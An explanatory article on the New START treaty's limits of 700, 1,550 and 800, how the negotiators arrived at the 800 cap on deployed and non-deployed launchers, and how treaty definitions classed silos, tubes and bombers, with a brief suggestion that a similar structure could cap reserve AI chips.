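# New START's limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers, and whether the same structure could cap AI chips held in reserve

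## The treaty, its three limits and the weapons they counted

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026. It set three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, loaded or empty. Only the limit of 800 covered idle equipment. A similar pair of limits could in principle apply to the chips that train and run AI models, which can also be stored or switched off. One limit would cap all the chips a party owns, and a lower one would cap those in use.

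Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The two sides had seven years to make their reductions, so the limits became binding only on 5 February 2018. Both had finished by that date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a briefing for members of the US Congress. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, they extended it for the five years that its text allowed. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. In September 2025 it proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for one more year, but Washington did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the rest of this chronology. Nothing had replaced the treaty by late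 September 2026, when DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported Moscow's complaint about the delay in starting talks.

### The weapons

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based rocket that burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. Under the treaty, a land-based missile counted as an ICBM if its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres. The State Department told the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* that this figure comes from the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of Russia. A submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM, works the same way. Its range threshold was only 600 kilometres, which the negotiators chose to exclude short-range naval weapons.

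The treaty defined a heavy bomber, such as the American B-52 or the Russian Tu-95, as one that could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling or that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Only heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons counted toward the limits.

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. One ballistic missile can carry several, each inside a reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it from the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. The treaty counted each reentry vehicle on a deployed ballistic missile as one warhead, even if it held a conventional explosive.

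A launcher is the device that holds a long-range missile, prepares it for launch and fires it. On land, a launcher is either a silo, a reinforced shaft in the ground, or a vehicle that carries the missile and raises it upright to fire. At sea, it is a tube in a submarine's hull. The treaty counted each tube, so a submarine with twenty tubes would add twenty launchers.

A missile and its launcher are separate objects. Crews lift missiles out of silos for maintenance and put back the same missile or a different one, and factories build spares that may never go into a silo. The treaty text, in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), sets a separate starting point for each. A new missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory. A new silo became subject to it when workers first installed and closed its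 door, and a submarine tube when the submarine first entered the water, which could be well before any missile went in.

All the American missile types that existed at the time were transported and stored in separate stages, so the parties agreed to count the first stage alone as the missile. They counted a missile that came as a complete round in a sealed launch canister together with its canister. Without these rules, a side could have disputed whether a missile in separate stages counted as a missile.

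A bomber has no separate launcher. The aircraft delivers its weapons and can return, so the negotiators could include the same aircraft in every count without deciding which part of it to count.

### Three limits, three units

Article II of the treaty sets the three limits, and Article III gives the rules for counting toward them. The deployed limit of 700 covered deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers. A missile counted as deployed if it was in a launcher, with some exceptions, such as for testing. The limit of 1,550 covered the warheads on those missiles and bombers. The total limit of 800 covered ICBM and SLBM launchers, with or without missiles in them, and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers, including those under repair.

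The deployed limit counted missiles, while the total limit counted launchers. Official summaries tend to blur this distinction. The Congressional Research Service and the U.S. Department of Defense both describe the 700 as "within" the total of 800, which cannot be literally right because missiles are not launchers. The shorthand works in practice because every deployed missile occupies exactly one launcher. A side with 700 deployed missiles and bombers therefore had at least 700 launchers and bombers under the total limit, which left room for at most 100 others.

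Applying Article III to a few ordinary cases shows how far apart the three counts could drift.

| Item | Toward 700 | Toward 1,550 | Toward 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo holding a missile with three warheads | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The same silo after a crew removes the missile | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The removed missile, in a storage building | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A warhead in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear-equipped bomber at its air base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
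| The same bomber at a repair facility | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Surprisingly, either side could build as many spare missiles as it liked (third row). A stored missile did not count toward the deployed limit because it was not in a launcher, or toward the total limit because it was not itself a launcher.

Neither side could legally hide its stored missiles. Article IV listed the kinds of place where a stored missile could be, such as storage, repair and production facilities, and limited transit between them to 30 days. Each missile had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, and the two governments kept a shared database of where every missile was. According to the Congressional Research Service, if one side spotted the other's missile at a place not on the list, that alone was a violation, regardless of how many missiles the other side had.

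New START does not limit the number of spare missiles. The Arms Control Association argues that they matter less when launchers are scarce, since a missile without a launcher poses little threat. That seems right for a first salvo but is less reassuring for a second, because some launchers survive firing and can be reloaded. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* describes a hypothetical Russian mobile launcher followed by a vehicle carrying as many reloads as its commanders want, an option that suits mobile forces much better than American silos. The Arms Control Association points to an agreed statement attached to the treaty, in which both sides accepted a ban on systems for "rapid reload". The ban reduces the reload problem but does not limit the stockpile. Even in the critic's scenario, the mobile launcher itself still counts toward the 800.

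The treaty also set no limit on stored warheads, and the American side welcomed the omission. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) treats this reserve as a hedge, since the United States could put more warheads on its missiles and bombers if one warhead type proved faulty or relations with Russia deteriorated.

### How START had counted

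New START replaced START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which expired in December 2009. START allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its text, in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, counted a deployed missile "and its associated launcher" as one unit. New START later separated the two.

The pairing rested on a rule that each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one missile, whether or not a missile was in it. If a crew took an ICBM out of its silo and left it elsewhere on the base, the missile still counted as though it were in the silo. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines a deployed ICBM as one that a deployed launcher contains, or "is considered to" contain.

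The presumption took effect very early. A new silo counted as holding a missile once its builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. Every tube in a new submarine counted as full from the day the hull went into the water.

To count warheads under START, the two sides agreed on a number for each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of deployed launchers for that type. In most cases, the agreed number was the largest number of warheads that either side had tested on the missile. A side with 100 silos for a missile with an agreed number of three would have been counted as having 300 warheads, even if half the silos were empty and the missiles in the other half carried one warhead each. The two sides could agree on a lower number for some types, but only for whole bases or whole oceans, not for single missiles.

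The Congressional Research Service attributes START's elaborate rules to the suspicion of the late Cold War. That suspicion may also explain why both sides accepted a count that everybody knew was too high. Satellite images can show a silo but not what is inside it. By counting every silo as full, each side got a reliable upper bound on the other's force without having to trust its word about the contents.

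START's counting rules put a country with empty silos at a disadvantage. The United States took its last Peacekeeper missiles out of 50 silos in 2005 and emptied another 50, which had held Minuteman III missiles, by 2008. Because it did not destroy the silos, START counted 100 missiles that were no longer in them, along with all the warheads attributed to those missiles, until the treaty expired.

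START did limit some idle equipment. It allowed each side no more than 110 non-deployed mobile launchers and 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, and it capped launchers for testing and training. The Senate committee was correct that START had no equivalent to New START's ceiling on all launchers, deployed and non-deployed, but capping reserves was not new in 2010. New START was looser than START in one respect, because it dropped the cap of 250 on non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers.

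The Moscow Treaty of 2002 came between the two. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, let each side decide which warheads those were, and set no limit on launchers.

### Counting what is there

New START dropped the presumption that launchers held missiles and counted a launcher as deployed only if it contained one. When a crew removed a missile, even for routine maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side so that the database could be updated. The parties also counted warheads on ballistic missiles by the number of reentry vehicles actually on each missile, so two missiles of the same type could have different totals.

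Under the new rules, the 100 empty American silos no longer counted toward the deployed limit or the warhead limit. They still counted toward the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers until the Air Force put them permanently out of use.

An actual count of warheads is fairer than a presumed one, but it is harder to check because a satellite photograph is no longer enough. The parties relied on declarations backed by spot checks. Ten times a year, each side could send inspectors to one of the other's operating bases. The hosts first gave them a list of how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then picked a missile, and the hosts had to let them count its reentry vehicles, which could stay covered as long as the number was clear. Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but this still deterred cheating, because a side with extra warheads on some of its missiles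 could not know which missile the inspectors would choose. Each side could make another eight inspections a year at places such as storage and repair facilities, where there might be only non-deployed equipment.

Bombers were the exception. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given a total of zero, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* concedes. The negotiators agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead. The Arms Control Association puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20 weapons, so a fleet of 60 would have counted as 60 warheads while being able to carry 960 to 1,200. The State Department defended the rule on the ground that bombers are slow and poorly suited to a surprise attack. That is a reasonable argument about stability, but the rule also meant that the 1,550-warhead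 limit never fully measured what either side could deliver.

Because New START counted only the missiles actually in place, a side could also move the missiles from 100 silos into storage, where no limit applied, and lower its deployed count by 100 while keeping the silos in working order. It would have gained nothing by doing this under START. The emptied silos still counted toward New START's total limit, which the State Department justified by the risk of a "break out", a rapid expansion beyond the treaty's limits.

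## Why a limit on all launchers was added above the limit of 700

Russia proposed the total limit, and the United States resisted it for most of the negotiation. Official American accounts leave this out. The U.S. Department of Defense, for example, says that "the Parties agreed to pursue" a third limit as the talks went on. American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks give a fuller account. Semenov (2021) draws on those cables and on the writings of Anatoly Antonov, who led the Russian delegation, in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, a history from the Moscow think tank PIR Center. Semenov counts the total limit among Russia's main achievements in the talks. The Americans' own record of a November 2009 meeting also describes the limit as Russia's proposal, which makes it less likely that Semenov's account merely reflects a Russian bias.

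### From two limits to three

In May 2009 the American delegation gave the Russians the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Non-Paper on Elements of a START Follow-on Treaty* (2009), which outlined the treaty the Americans wanted. It proposed one limit on deployed warheads and another on deployed launchers and bombers. The treaty would exclude launchers that could no longer support working missiles, even though START still counted them. It would also exclude bombers that would need a lot of time and money to return to service.

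In a written reply on 1 June, included in U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-I)* (2009), the Russians insisted that the treaty reduce missiles and bombers as well as warheads. Antonov summarized this argument throughout the talks by saying that "warheads do not fly on their own". The Russians also complained that the American outline would let a side build as many strategic missiles as it liked, with hardly any checks. They were willing to discuss the disused launchers separately.

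This stemmed from a difference between the two forces. *New START* (Pifer, 2010) explained shortly before the signing that the United States planned to meet a lower warhead limit mostly by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them. The missiles and launchers would stay. Russia had much less to put back, because it normally loaded its missiles with as many warheads as they could carry. This had long been suspected, and *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, Kristensen's analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, found that the first treaty data more or less confirmed it. A treaty that limited only deployed weapons would therefore have left the United States with a large reserve and Russia with a small one.

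Russian negotiators called this the American "upload potential". They used the phrase both for adding stored warheads to missiles already in their launchers and for putting missiles back into empty launchers. A limit on launchers can directly restrict only the second.

According to a cable cited by Semenov, the Russians already wanted three separate limits at a session on 1 June, on warheads, on delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and on launchers with or without missiles. Three weeks later they proposed a text for the two presidents to sign in Moscow with only two limits, 500 delivery vehicles and 1,675 warheads. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-II)* (2009) reports that Antonov wanted to keep the text simple because the delegations could not settle their differences before the summit.

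The Joint Understanding that Obama and Medvedev signed on 6 July also had two limits, both given as ranges: 500 to 1,100 for delivery vehicles and 1,500 to 1,675 for warheads. The ends of each range were the two countries' opening positions. Russia wanted a lower limit on delivery vehicles and a higher one on warheads (500 and 1,675) than the United States did (1,100 and 1,500).

When the Russians pressed for a limit on all launchers that autumn, the American delegation objected that the presidents had not provided for one. By 1 October the delegations had included the dispute in a list of unresolved issues drawn up at the end of their fifth round.

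### The argument over empty launchers

The limit Russia had in mind would cover disused silos, silos for testing and training, submarines in long overhaul and new submarines that had not yet received missiles. Semenov reports that the Russians were worried mainly about the Trident submarines rather than the disused American silos. The US Navy had 14 of these submarines with 24 tubes each, and each Trident missile could carry up to eight warheads, which gives a maximum of 2,688. Russian military experts put the fleet's capacity at more than 2,000 warheads. Two of the submarines were in overhaul, with their tubes empty. The Russian negotiators said that members of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, believed the Navy could load these two quickly, and that they might refuse to ratify a treaty that left them out.

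Those two submarines had 48 tubes, enough for 384 warheads. The other twelve already had missiles in their tubes, so counting empty launchers would not affect them. Russia could reduce their capacity only by getting a total so low that the Navy had to give up some tubes, which may be why Russia pressed for a low number as well as for the limit itself.

The Americans answered that a limit on deployed missiles and bombers, with their associated launchers, was enough. They admitted to having spare warheads in storage. Instead of a third limit, they offered to declare and cap the number of these warheads at bomber bases and to work out inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation, also argued that loading the spare warheads would take long enough for Russian satellites to give warning. The Americans then proposed a limit on non-deployed road-mobile missiles, which only Russia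 had. This conflicted with Russia's long-standing objection to special rules for any one kind of weapon.

The two sides also disagreed about what "deployed" meant. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-on Negotiations, Geneva* (2009) records a meeting on 10 November between Ted Warner, the Pentagon's representative, and Colonel Ilin, the deputy head of the Russian delegation. The Americans still favoured something close to START's rule, under which a launcher counted as deployed whether or not it held a missile. The Russians wanted to count a launcher as deployed only while a missile was in it. Warner suggested a grace period of 72 to 96 hours, so that crews could take a missile out for a short job at the base without the need for a notification. The Russians refused, saying that they did not mind sending notifications, which would give a real picture of each base.

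The treaty adopted the Russian definition. Warner himself had said at the meeting that the American approach, which came from START, was not always easy to interpret.

Later in the meeting, Warner proposed that the tubes of a submarine in long overhaul should not count toward the limit on deployed weapons. Ilin agreed. Another Russian delegate, Koshelev, then asked how many launchers would fall under the treaty's reporting rules but none of its limits. He said this sounded more like taking weapons off alert than reducing them. Ilin said Russia had proposed the third limit for such launchers, including those awaiting elimination or conversion. Warner replied that he had not meant to reopen the question.

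But his own proposal had reopened it. Each time the delegations agreed to treat something as non-deployed, whether a submarine in overhaul, a new submarine on sea trials or a bomber under repair, they added to the weapons that a treaty with only two limits would not cover.

### How the numbers became 700 and 800

| | Russia, deployed | United States, deployed | Russia, all launchers and bombers | United States, all launchers and bombers |
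|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 500 | 1,100 | none in the text | none in the text |
| Later in the talks | 550 | about 800 | 600 | 850 |
| Treaty | 700 | 700 | 800 | 800 |

After the Moscow summit, the Americans lowered their proposed limit to about 800 delivery vehicles, roughly the number they had deployed, according to the Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue*. Russia had about 620 in use. Semenov gives two reasons why the American delegation wanted high ceilings. The Obama administration was still reviewing its nuclear policy and had not decided what forces to keep. It had also accepted that long-range missiles with conventional warheads would count toward the limit, and it wanted room for some of these.

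By 9 November Russia had raised its proposed limit on deployed missiles and bombers from 500 to 550, and it wanted a total of 600 that included empty launchers. The Americans wanted a total of at least 850. In late October Antonov had told Gottemoeller in private that even a total of 700 would be a serious concession for Russia. The treaty included the third limit Russia wanted but set it at 800, which was 200 above Russia's figure and 50 below the American minimum.

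Much of the bargaining took place outside the negotiating rooms. General James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, made the Russians an offer that autumn. According to the environmental group Bellona, an American official called it a "judicious compromise" but gave no figure. Outsiders guessed about 700. Gottemoeller also asked Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to come to Geneva and meet his Russian counterpart. Brooks, the last chief negotiator of START, writes in *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (2021), a review of her memoir, that this meeting decided nothing but persuaded the Russians to work on the issue seriously. Semenov adds that the two sides exchanged package offers, in which one side could concede on launcher numbers in return for a concession on something else. In early 2010 the Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing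 Unclear* described signs of a settlement between 600 and 700 delivery vehicles, and the final limit was 700.

According to Brooks, the delegations negotiated all three limits and the presidents then agreed to them. In the earlier START talks, presidents and foreign ministers had settled the main numbers.

It is unclear why the total was 800 rather than 750 or 850. The State Department's explanation to the Senate does not show how the number was derived. Semenov attributes it to the package deals without describing what was traded. Brooks's review of Gottemoeller's memoir does not explain it, and neither does Stanford FSI's *Negotiating with Russia and the Art of the Nuclear Arms Deal*, a summary of an interview with her about the book.

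The best guess is that a limit of 800 suited the force that the United States planned to keep. Pifer wrote that the limits accommodated American plans for 400 to 450 land-based missiles, up to 336 missiles on 14 submarines and a small number of bombers. Kristensen put the number of bombers with a real nuclear mission at about 60. With 400 land-based missiles, these figures add up to 796, just under the limit. With 450, the total is 846, close to the 850 that the United States had asked for. The match could be a coincidence, and no published document shows that either side did this sum.

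### The official reason

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* justifies the total limit in two sentences, which leave some of the reasoning unstated. The limit restricts breakout by capping the empty launchers and idle bombers that a side could bring into use. Each side must also stay within a fixed total when it decides whether to build and store new systems or keep old ones.

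Under New START's counting rules, an empty launcher does not count as deployed. If it had limited only deployed weapons, a side with 700 loaded silos could have kept any number of empty ones without violating the treaty.

Empty silos are dangerous only if their owner can fill them. New START did not limit spare missiles or stored warheads, so a side could legally own everything it needed to fill its empty silos. During the talks, the Russians described how crews would mount stored warheads on stored missiles and then lower the missiles into the empty launchers. In the example, a side could go from 700 loaded silos to 1,000 without building anything new. Gottemoeller's reply about satellite warning addressed how fast the Americans could add weapons, not whether they could.

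The argument also depends on launchers being harder to obtain than missiles, a condition the State Department does not mention. If a side could dig a new silo as quickly as it could fill an old one, a cap on empty silos would achieve very little. The condition holds for these weapons. A silo takes months of digging in view of satellites and a submarine takes years to build, whereas a missile can sit in a storage building until it is needed. By capping launchers, the negotiators limited the part of the weapon that was slow to replace and easy to count.

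The State Department's second sentence is about cost. With no total limit, a country could keep an old silo for little more than the cost of maintaining it. Under the limit, each empty silo or bomber at a repair facility took up one of 800 places, so a country near the limit had to decide whether to use that place for something else.

These reasons don't explain why the limit was 800 rather than some other number. A limit of 1,000 would also have stopped a side from keeping unlimited empty launchers, and a limit of 700 would have stopped it from keeping more launchers than it could legally fill. A cap on launchers also doesn't address upload, which requires no empty launchers and was the larger part of what the Russians feared.

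### Room for repairs

A limit of 700 on all launchers would have caused a practical problem, because some are always out of service. Pifer explains that the Navy removes a Trident submarine's 24 missiles before a long overhaul. The tubes then count as non-deployed until the Navy reloads them.

Two submarines in overhaul at once meant 48 empty tubes. If the treaty had limited all launchers and bombers to 700, the United States could have had at most 652 ready for use during that time, and fewer if any bombers were under repair. With a total limit of 800, it could keep 700 deployed and count the 48 empty tubes toward the other 100. The total would stay the same when one submarine came back and another went in. A country with exactly 700 deployed would only have to unload the second submarine before it reloaded the first.

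Both delegations had such cases in mind. At the meeting on 10 November, Warner raised submarine overhauls, and Russia's General Orlov pointed out that a new submarine could spend a year or so on trials before it received its missiles. He said that Russian bombers could be away for extensive repairs for about as long. But U.S. Mission Geneva's record of the discussion contains no calculation of a gap of 100 from repair schedules, and the State Department's analysis does not mention maintenance as a reason for the gap. It is therefore a reasonable inference, but not a confirmed fact, that the negotiators chose the gap to allow for repairs and trials. Russia's proposal of 550 and 600 had a gap of only 50. Two American submarines in overhaul would have used 48 of those places, leaving two in total for test silos and bombers under repair.

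Maintenance can explain why the total limit was higher than 700, but not why there was a total limit at all, because without one both countries could have had as many launchers under repair as they liked.

A country that deployed fewer than 700 missiles and bombers could also have more than 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers. With 521 deployed, for example, it could have 279 non-deployed, far more than it would need for repairs.

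### Which limit required cuts from which country

Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers in February 2011, when the treaty entered into force and the two countries exchanged data for the first time. The published summary of that data had only six numbers.

| | Limit from 2018 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
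| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

The United States was over all three limits. Russia was 179 below the first and 13 below the second, but 65 above the third.

Subtracting the first row from the last shows that the United States had 242 idle launchers and bombers and Russia had 344. Kristensen calls these non-deployed "missiles and bombers", but the figures don't include spare missiles. The 100 silos that the US Air Force had emptied by 2008 and the 48 tubes of the two submarines in overhaul made up 148 of the American total. The rest included test launchers and bombers under repair. Kristensen thought that Russia's 344 were mostly left over from retired land-based missiles, and he asked whether Russia would destroy or store them.

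In June 2010, Gottemoeller told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to expect this problem. Her *Opening Statement* (2010) used Russia as an example of how the three limits would affect the two countries differently. Russia had fewer working launchers than the United States, she said, but would have to eliminate a number of inactive submarines and land-based launchers to get down to 800. Data published a year later confirmed her account.

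They can also be used to test the complaint that New START required nothing of Russia. The complaint is fair for weapons in service. Russia met the limits on deployed missiles, bombers and warheads on the day the treaty took effect, seven years early. Kristensen said this made him wonder what the long delay over ratification had been about. Russia could have deployed 179 more missiles and bombers, but Pifer expected it to stay well below the limit because its proposal of 500 gave an idea of the force it was planning.

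The warhead limit still restricted Russia, even though it required no cut. Russia was only 13 warheads below the limit, so it could not have added many fully loaded missiles without removing warheads from others.

The complaint is wrong about the total limit, which was the only limit that forced Russia to cut anything. Russia had to remove at least 65 launchers or bombers from the count by 2018. Removing them would not have weakened its military much, because it had plenty of idle launchers to choose from. It may well have intended to scrap many of them anyway, since it had asked for a total limit itself and proposed 600, which would have required it to remove 265. The Americans had argued for a weaker limit of 850, which would have required Russia to remove only 15.

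Some of the American excess came from bombers that had no nuclear mission. About 84 of the 144 American bombers counted as deployed were in this group, and they counted only because they still carried some of the equipment for a nuclear mission. Without them, the American figure falls from 882 to 798, which is probably why the Arms Control Association wrote in early 2010 that the United States deployed about 800. Even so, the United States would have had to remove about 100 working missiles and bombers from the deployed count, whereas Russia had to remove none.

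Russia's 65 was also a minimum. Russia was developing two new missiles, the submarine-launched Bulava and the land-based Topol-M, and any new launchers it built for them would count toward the 800. Once Russia reached that limit, it would have to remove an old launcher for each new one.

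## What made a silo, a submarine tube or a bomber deployed or non-deployed

Under the treaty, the idle launchers and bombers in the February 2011 data were "non-deployed". The negotiators defined this term exactly in the Protocol, a long technical document that forms part of the treaty. Either country could move a launcher or bomber between the deployed and non-deployed categories whenever it liked. This changed the country's count under the deployed limit but not under the total limit.

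### The definitions

Part One of the Protocol defines a deployed ICBM launcher as a silo or mobile launcher "that contains an ICBM", unless it is a test launcher, a training launcher or a launcher at a space launch facility, where ballistic missiles carry objects into space. A deployed SLBM launcher is a tube that contains an SLBM on a submarine that has entered the water, unless the tube is for testing or training. Almost every other launcher is non-deployed. A missile is deployed only if it is in a deployed launcher.

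The Protocol treats bombers differently from silos and submarine tubes. A heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons counts as deployed, whether or not it is carrying any, unless it is a test aircraft or is at a repair or production facility.

The negotiators classified launchers by their contents and bombers by their location and purpose. Bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons, so classifying them by contents would have made them all non-deployed. START had a simpler rule. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, it counted all nuclear-equipped bombers except test aircraft as deployed, even during repairs.

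The Protocol defines a deployed ICBM launcher as one that contains an ICBM of any kind, which a person can check by looking into the silo. A deployed ICBM is one in a deployed launcher, and a non-deployed launcher is one without a deployed ICBM in it. New Paradigms Forum complains that these definitions are circular and that the word "deployed" has no definition of its own. The second point is true, but the definitions are not circular, because the first doesn't depend on whether the missile is deployed. The awkward wording also lets a test silo count as non-deployed even when it is full. A test silo is never a deployed launcher, so a missile inside it is not a deployed missile.

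The Protocol's definition of a launcher covers any device "intended or used" to hold and fire a missile. Because of the word "intended", it includes the empty tubes of a new submarine.

### Silos and submarine tubes

Taking a missile out of its silo made both the missile and the silo non-deployed, even if the crew was only replacing a faulty part. The owner had five days to report the removal and had to send a second notice when the missile went back. Because Russia had refused Warner's grace period, New START required both notices even for a repair that took an afternoon. Under the U.S. State Department's text of START, removing and returning a missile would not have changed the count if the missile stayed at the base.

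The parties could track empty launchers more closely than warheads added to missiles, because the five-day rule did not apply to warheads. If the same crew had left the missile in place and added two warheads, no notice would have been due. The other side would have seen the change only in the next six-monthly data exchange, and only as part of a total.

The Congressional Research Service notes that launchers and bombers counted toward the limit of 800 until their owner converted or eliminated them, so a silo counted no matter how long it had been empty.

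The treaty classed each tube on a submarine separately. A Trident submarine in overhaul with every tube empty counted as 24 non-deployed launchers. If the US Navy had removed only four missiles, the submarine would have had 20 deployed launchers and four non-deployed ones. Once the parties agreed to class launchers by their contents, they no longer needed the separate rule Warner had proposed for overhauls, because an empty tube was non-deployed whether the submarine was in a shipyard or at sea.

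### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher without its missile is non-deployed and counts only toward the total limit.

The rules on movement were stricter for empty mobile launchers than for loaded ones. A loaded launcher had to have an ICBM base as its permanent home, but its crew could take it anywhere in the country for any length of time. An empty one had to stay at certain kinds of site or be in transit between them. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that mobile missiles in the field are likely to survive an attack and are therefore stabilizing. A country that expects its missiles to survive has less reason to fire them early in a crisis. This argument does not apply to empty launchers, and if a country hid one in a forest, the other side would have reason to suspect a secret reserve.

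Much as under START, the parties presumed that a sealed canister held a missile from the time it left the place where it was loaded until the missile had been fired or removed for elimination. A vehicle carrying such a canister would therefore have counted as deployed even if technicians had temporarily removed the missile for some other reason. Canisters containing training models were exempt. The State Department gives no reason for the presumption, but the rule spared the parties from arguing about the contents of a container that neither wanted to open.

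### Launchers for testing, training and space launch

New START always classed test launchers as non-deployed, even when they held missiles. A test launcher was one on a test range, which had to be separate from any operating ICBM base. A country with 50 loaded test silos would have added 50 launchers to its count under the total limit of 800 and none to its deployed count. The warheads on those missiles would not have counted toward the 1,550 limit either, because that limit included a missile's warheads only if the missile was deployed. The treaty set no separate cap on test launchers, so without the total limit a country could have built any number of them and kept them all loaded.

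Training silos also counted as non-deployed, and an ICBM base could have only one for each type of missile there. Russia said it had no mobile training launchers, so the parties did not define them.

The United States had four training silos at its three ICBM bases and three engineering models of silos at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. START had counted all seven as training launchers. New START counted none of them, because they were neither intended nor used to launch missiles and so did not meet its definition of a launcher. The definition removed all seven from the count without the United States having to do any work on them, though seven is a small number beside the limit of 800.

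Launchers at space launch facilities counted toward the total limit, whether or not they held a missile. The United States had none to declare, because all its launchers at these sites were of a type that did not count.

Soft-site launchers, meaning all fixed land-based launchers other than silos, such as open pads, were neither deployed nor non-deployed. The State Department describes this exemption in two slightly different ways. Its comments on Article II exempt soft-site launchers "when used for testing, training, or space launch", while its comments on the definition exempt them all.

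On the broader reading, a country could have built any number of pads without counting them toward its limit of 800, but the rules on missiles would have restricted their use. A missile on an uncounted pad would itself have been non-deployed, and non-deployed missiles were allowed only at certain kinds of site, such as test ranges and storage facilities. On the narrower reading, a loaded pad outside those sites would have counted as a deployed launcher, which could be based only at an ICBM base. Either way, a country could not have lawfully set up loaded pads across the countryside. The text does not rule out a large number of pads on a test range, but they would have stood in the open, visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack.

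### Bombers

The definition of a repair facility had a large effect on the count of deployed bombers. A repair facility was a site outside an air base that the owner had chosen to declare as one. A bomber having an engine changed in a hangar at its own base therefore remained deployed, even if it could not fly for weeks. Flying it to a declared repair facility made it non-deployed on arrival, whether or not anything was wrong with it.

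A country with 60 bombers could have flown 20 of them to a depot and reduced both its deployed count and its warhead count by 20. A serviceable bomber at a depot needs only a pilot and fuel to become deployed again, whereas an empty silo needs a missile and a crew with lifting equipment before it can be used. Non-deployed status was therefore weak evidence that a bomber was out of action. The total limit avoided this problem because it counted bombers whether they were deployed or not.

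Under the same definitions, some retired bombers counted as deployed. The United States sends old aircraft to Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona to await scrapping. An agreed statement attached to the treaty provided that nuclear-equipped bombers awaiting elimination or undergoing conversion there would count as deployed. The database listed them as based at an ordinary air base and temporarily located at Davis-Monthan. A B-52 awaiting scrapping therefore counted toward all three treaty limits, even though a working B-52 at a repair depot counted toward only one.

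The State Department does not explain this choice. The choice gave the United States a reason to finish scrapping the aircraft, because parking them in the desert would not alone lower any of its counts.

A visit to another airfield did not change a bomber's status. The parties recorded both each bomber's home base and its current location, so one aircraft could appear in the data for two places, but they counted it only at its home base. If a visit lasted more than 24 hours, the owner had to report it. START had required such notices only for visits to other declared sites within the country.

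Bombers that could carry only conventional weapons counted as neither deployed nor non-deployed. The country that owned them had to make sure the other side could tell them apart from nuclear-equipped bombers of the same type.

### When equipment began to count and where it could be

A new launcher or bomber usually counted toward the limit of 800 before it was ready for use. The treaty text from the U.S. Department of State sets a different starting point for counting each kind of equipment and restricts where most of it could be while non-deployed.

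| | Began to count when | Where it could be while non-deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Workers first installed and closed its door | At an ICBM base or another permitted kind of site |
| Mobile launcher | It first left the factory | At a permitted kind of site, or in transit for up to 30 days |
| Submarine tube | The submarine first entered the water | Anywhere |
| Nuclear-equipped bomber | Its airframe first left the assembly building | At a repair or production facility, or at a flight test centre if it was a test bomber |

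A country could also add a bomber to the count by refitting an existing aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. The aircraft began to count when it left the building where it was converted.

New START's rule for silos was looser than START's, under which a silo counted no later than twelve months after digging began. On the plain wording of New START's Article III, a silo without a door did not count, so a country could in principle have dug and lined a row of silos, left off the doors and added nothing to its total. Satellites would have seen the work, and the other side could have complained to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's body for disputes.

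Launchers for prototype missiles did not count toward the total limit. A missile was a prototype during its first 20 test flights, as long as its owner had not deployed any launchers for it. Its launchers began to count when the owner declared the missile a new type, which it had to do after the twentieth flight or 30 days before deployment, whichever came first. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the exemption was meant to let a country change or cancel a programme before it affected the limits.

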